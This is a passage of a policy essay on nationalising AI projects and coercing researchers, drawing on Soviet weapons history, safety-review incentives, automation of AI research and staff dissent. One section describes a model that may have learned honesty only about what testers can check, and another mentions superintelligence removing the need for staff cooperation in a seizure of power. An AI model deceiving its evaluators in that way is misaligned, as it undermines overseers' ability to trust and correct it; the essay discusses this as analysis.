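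A government could in principle seize AI companies outright, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for public ownership. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) considers seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects governments to gain influence through shareholdings, purchasing, export controls and access to computers. Even a complete takeover would give the state only the machines and the models, because the staff could resign.

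An international project would have even less power over its staff. Liguori is an Italian who lived in London and worked for an American company. If she had joined Forethought's project at an American site and then wanted to leave, the American government could have cancelled her visa, but that would not have kept her there. Britain would have had little claim on her, and Italy, which is not a founding member, would have had good reason to help her get home. The Soviet Union could keep its German specialists for ten years because Germany had lost the war and could not demand them back.

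Member governments might also withdraw their citizens. Forethought suggests that other countries could press the United States to accept an international project by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American ones. They could make the same threat after the international project began, so it could lose some of its best people in a trade dispute, even if they were content.

### Why safety research is the hard case

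AI safety researchers try to make sure that a system does what its developers intend, and to find out when it might not, but their results are hard to check. *AI 2027* describes a developer that writes down goals and rules for a model and trains the model to follow them, but cannot look inside to see whether the training worked. The developer can only report that the model seems to be following the rules so far. The model may have learned to be honest in general, or only about what its testers can check.

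A researcher who didn't want to be there could run the standard tests, write a competent report and do no more. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models under review have a serious flaw. A careful team finds 18 of them, a half-hearted team finds 10, and neither rejects a sound model.

| | Careful team | Half-hearted team |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models found | 18 | 10 |
| Models approved | 82 | 90 |
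| Flawed models approved by mistake | 2 | 10 |

The manager sees only the first two rows. The half-hearted team seems to have reviewed better models, and it approves more of them, which a manager in a hurry will like. The last row becomes known when something goes wrong, perhaps years later and perhaps all at once.

Bonuses don't easily solve this. If the manager pays for each flaw found, the team has a reason to report trivial ones. If he pays for years without an accident, he rewards luck as much as skill. He could secretly plant flaws in some models and count how many the team finds, which would expose the laziest reviewers. But he can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of, and the most dangerous flaws may be of other kinds.

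The plutonium plant at Chelyabinsk-40 shows the risk when managers can measure output but not harm. They knew how much plutonium they had delivered, but their workers' cancers took years to appear. The Soviet system did well on what it tested but was careless about much else.

Fear would make matters worse. The most useful thing a safety researcher can do is say that a model is not ready, which is bad news for everyone above him. He would be reluctant to say so if he could lose his freedom for causing a delay.

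However, coerced theorists did do original work in the Soviet Union, as Sakharov's "layer cake" hydrogen bomb design shows. His group's official task was to check another group's design, which is fairly close to safety research. The theorists gave their superiors a correct but unwelcome answer, and nobody punished them for it.

This shows that compulsion does not always spoil critical work, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The theorists soon had a better design to replace the bad one, whereas a safety team can often propose only delay. A test could also have settled the argument, since a bomb built to the rejected design would have visibly failed. And for every scientist like Sakharov there may have been several like Landau, and there is no record of the ideas they didn't contribute.

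A reluctant researcher who distrusts the project and enjoys finding fault with it might be a better critic than an enthusiast. That is a good reason to hire sceptics and protect them when they object, but a poor reason to conscript them, because a conscript who thinks the whole project is wrong may want it to fail.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work, and the figure doesn't mean the company could manage with a quarter fewer people. It also needs independent confirmation, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But if the trend is roughly right, a government might soon need far fewer willing researchers than Aschenbrenner's few hundred.

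*Situational Awareness* predicts in a footnote that AI will have replaced most laboratory employees by the time superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) arrives. The scenario in *AI 2027* includes an intermediate stage in which each researcher manages a team of AI systems.

Automation weakens the argument for coercion, because a project that needs only 50 people can probably find 50 volunteers. It can also pay them more and select them more carefully for their motives. The Soviet Union didn't have this option in 1945, when every part of its bomb project was short of trained people.

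However, the remaining human work would be harder to supervise. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, people will mostly choose the goals and check whether the systems can be trusted. A project might then have only a few dozen human researchers, nearly all doing work in which a manager cannot easily recognise half-hearted effort.

### Staff as a brake

Employees who can leave can also object, and their employers have to take some notice. At present, the head of an AI company who tried to seize power would need the employees' cooperation. Aschenbrenner, discussing this danger in a footnote, noted that superintelligence would remove that need.

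The dispute at Google shows how weak this brake can be. The safety researcher Alex Turner tried to stop the Pentagon contract before he resigned in June. He wrote a set of limits for government AI contracts in his own time, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he lobbied Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, but that Google quietly signed the contract without evaluating his proposal. Liguori helped to organise a demonstration in February and stopped working for a time after Google announced the contract. She later concluded that petitions had not been enough and told an interviewer, "We should have gone on strike this year."

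The pressure extends beyond Google. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. Departing employees have also told outsiders things they would not otherwise know. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October, said publicly that Google could do little to monitor how the military used its models after delivery. Google replies that it reviews military contracts against its principles, gives staff channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation. Hindustan Times reports that some current and former employees still feared that speaking publicly would hurt their careers.

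Very little of this could happen at a closed site. Employees of different companies could not easily find each other to sign a letter, and a researcher who described a secret contract on his website could go to prison. In 1954, Soviet scientists warned about thermonuclear war, but their warning went only to the country's leaders and never reached the public, which might have acted on it.

Not everyone thinks AI researchers should have this power. Nobody elected them, and Aschenbrenner argues that a democratic government with tested institutions is a more legitimate check than a company or its staff. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's top officials. That would help, but senators can ask only about problems they know of, and they often learn of those problems from employees. A closed project would need inspectors who could enter at will and staff who could speak to them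 safely.

### The argument from theft

The best argument for tight control is that a project that cannot keep its secrets helps its rivals. Aschenbrenner thought that China could easily steal the leading companies' methods and models, and that unvetted employees could betray a company unnoticed. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is secure against ordinary criminals but far from secure against a foreign state, and China could speed up its research by nearly half by stealing one model. A government that believed these claims would readily inconvenience a few hundred researchers to prevent such thefts.

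Some of the protection can come from guarding machines instead of people. A model is a very large file on particular computers. Forethought proposes encrypting it and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Such measures would stop many thefts without restricting where anyone lives or travels.

They would not protect methods, which researchers carry in their heads. A project does need vetting and rules about what people may discuss to protect those. It may also need to keep teams apart, although at Sarov that led to duplicated work. Isolation does not stop a determined insider. Klaus Fuchs had passed British security checks and was working behind the fence at Los Alamos when he spied for the Soviet Union out of political conviction. A project staffed with people who did not want to be there would have more employees with a motive to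 spy.

People who leave are a smaller problem in a fast-moving field, because what they know soon goes out of date. The Soviet government kept its German specialists away from secret work for a few years before releasing them. An AI project could pay departing researchers a full salary to stay out of the field until their knowledge was outdated, and let them live wherever they liked in the meantime.
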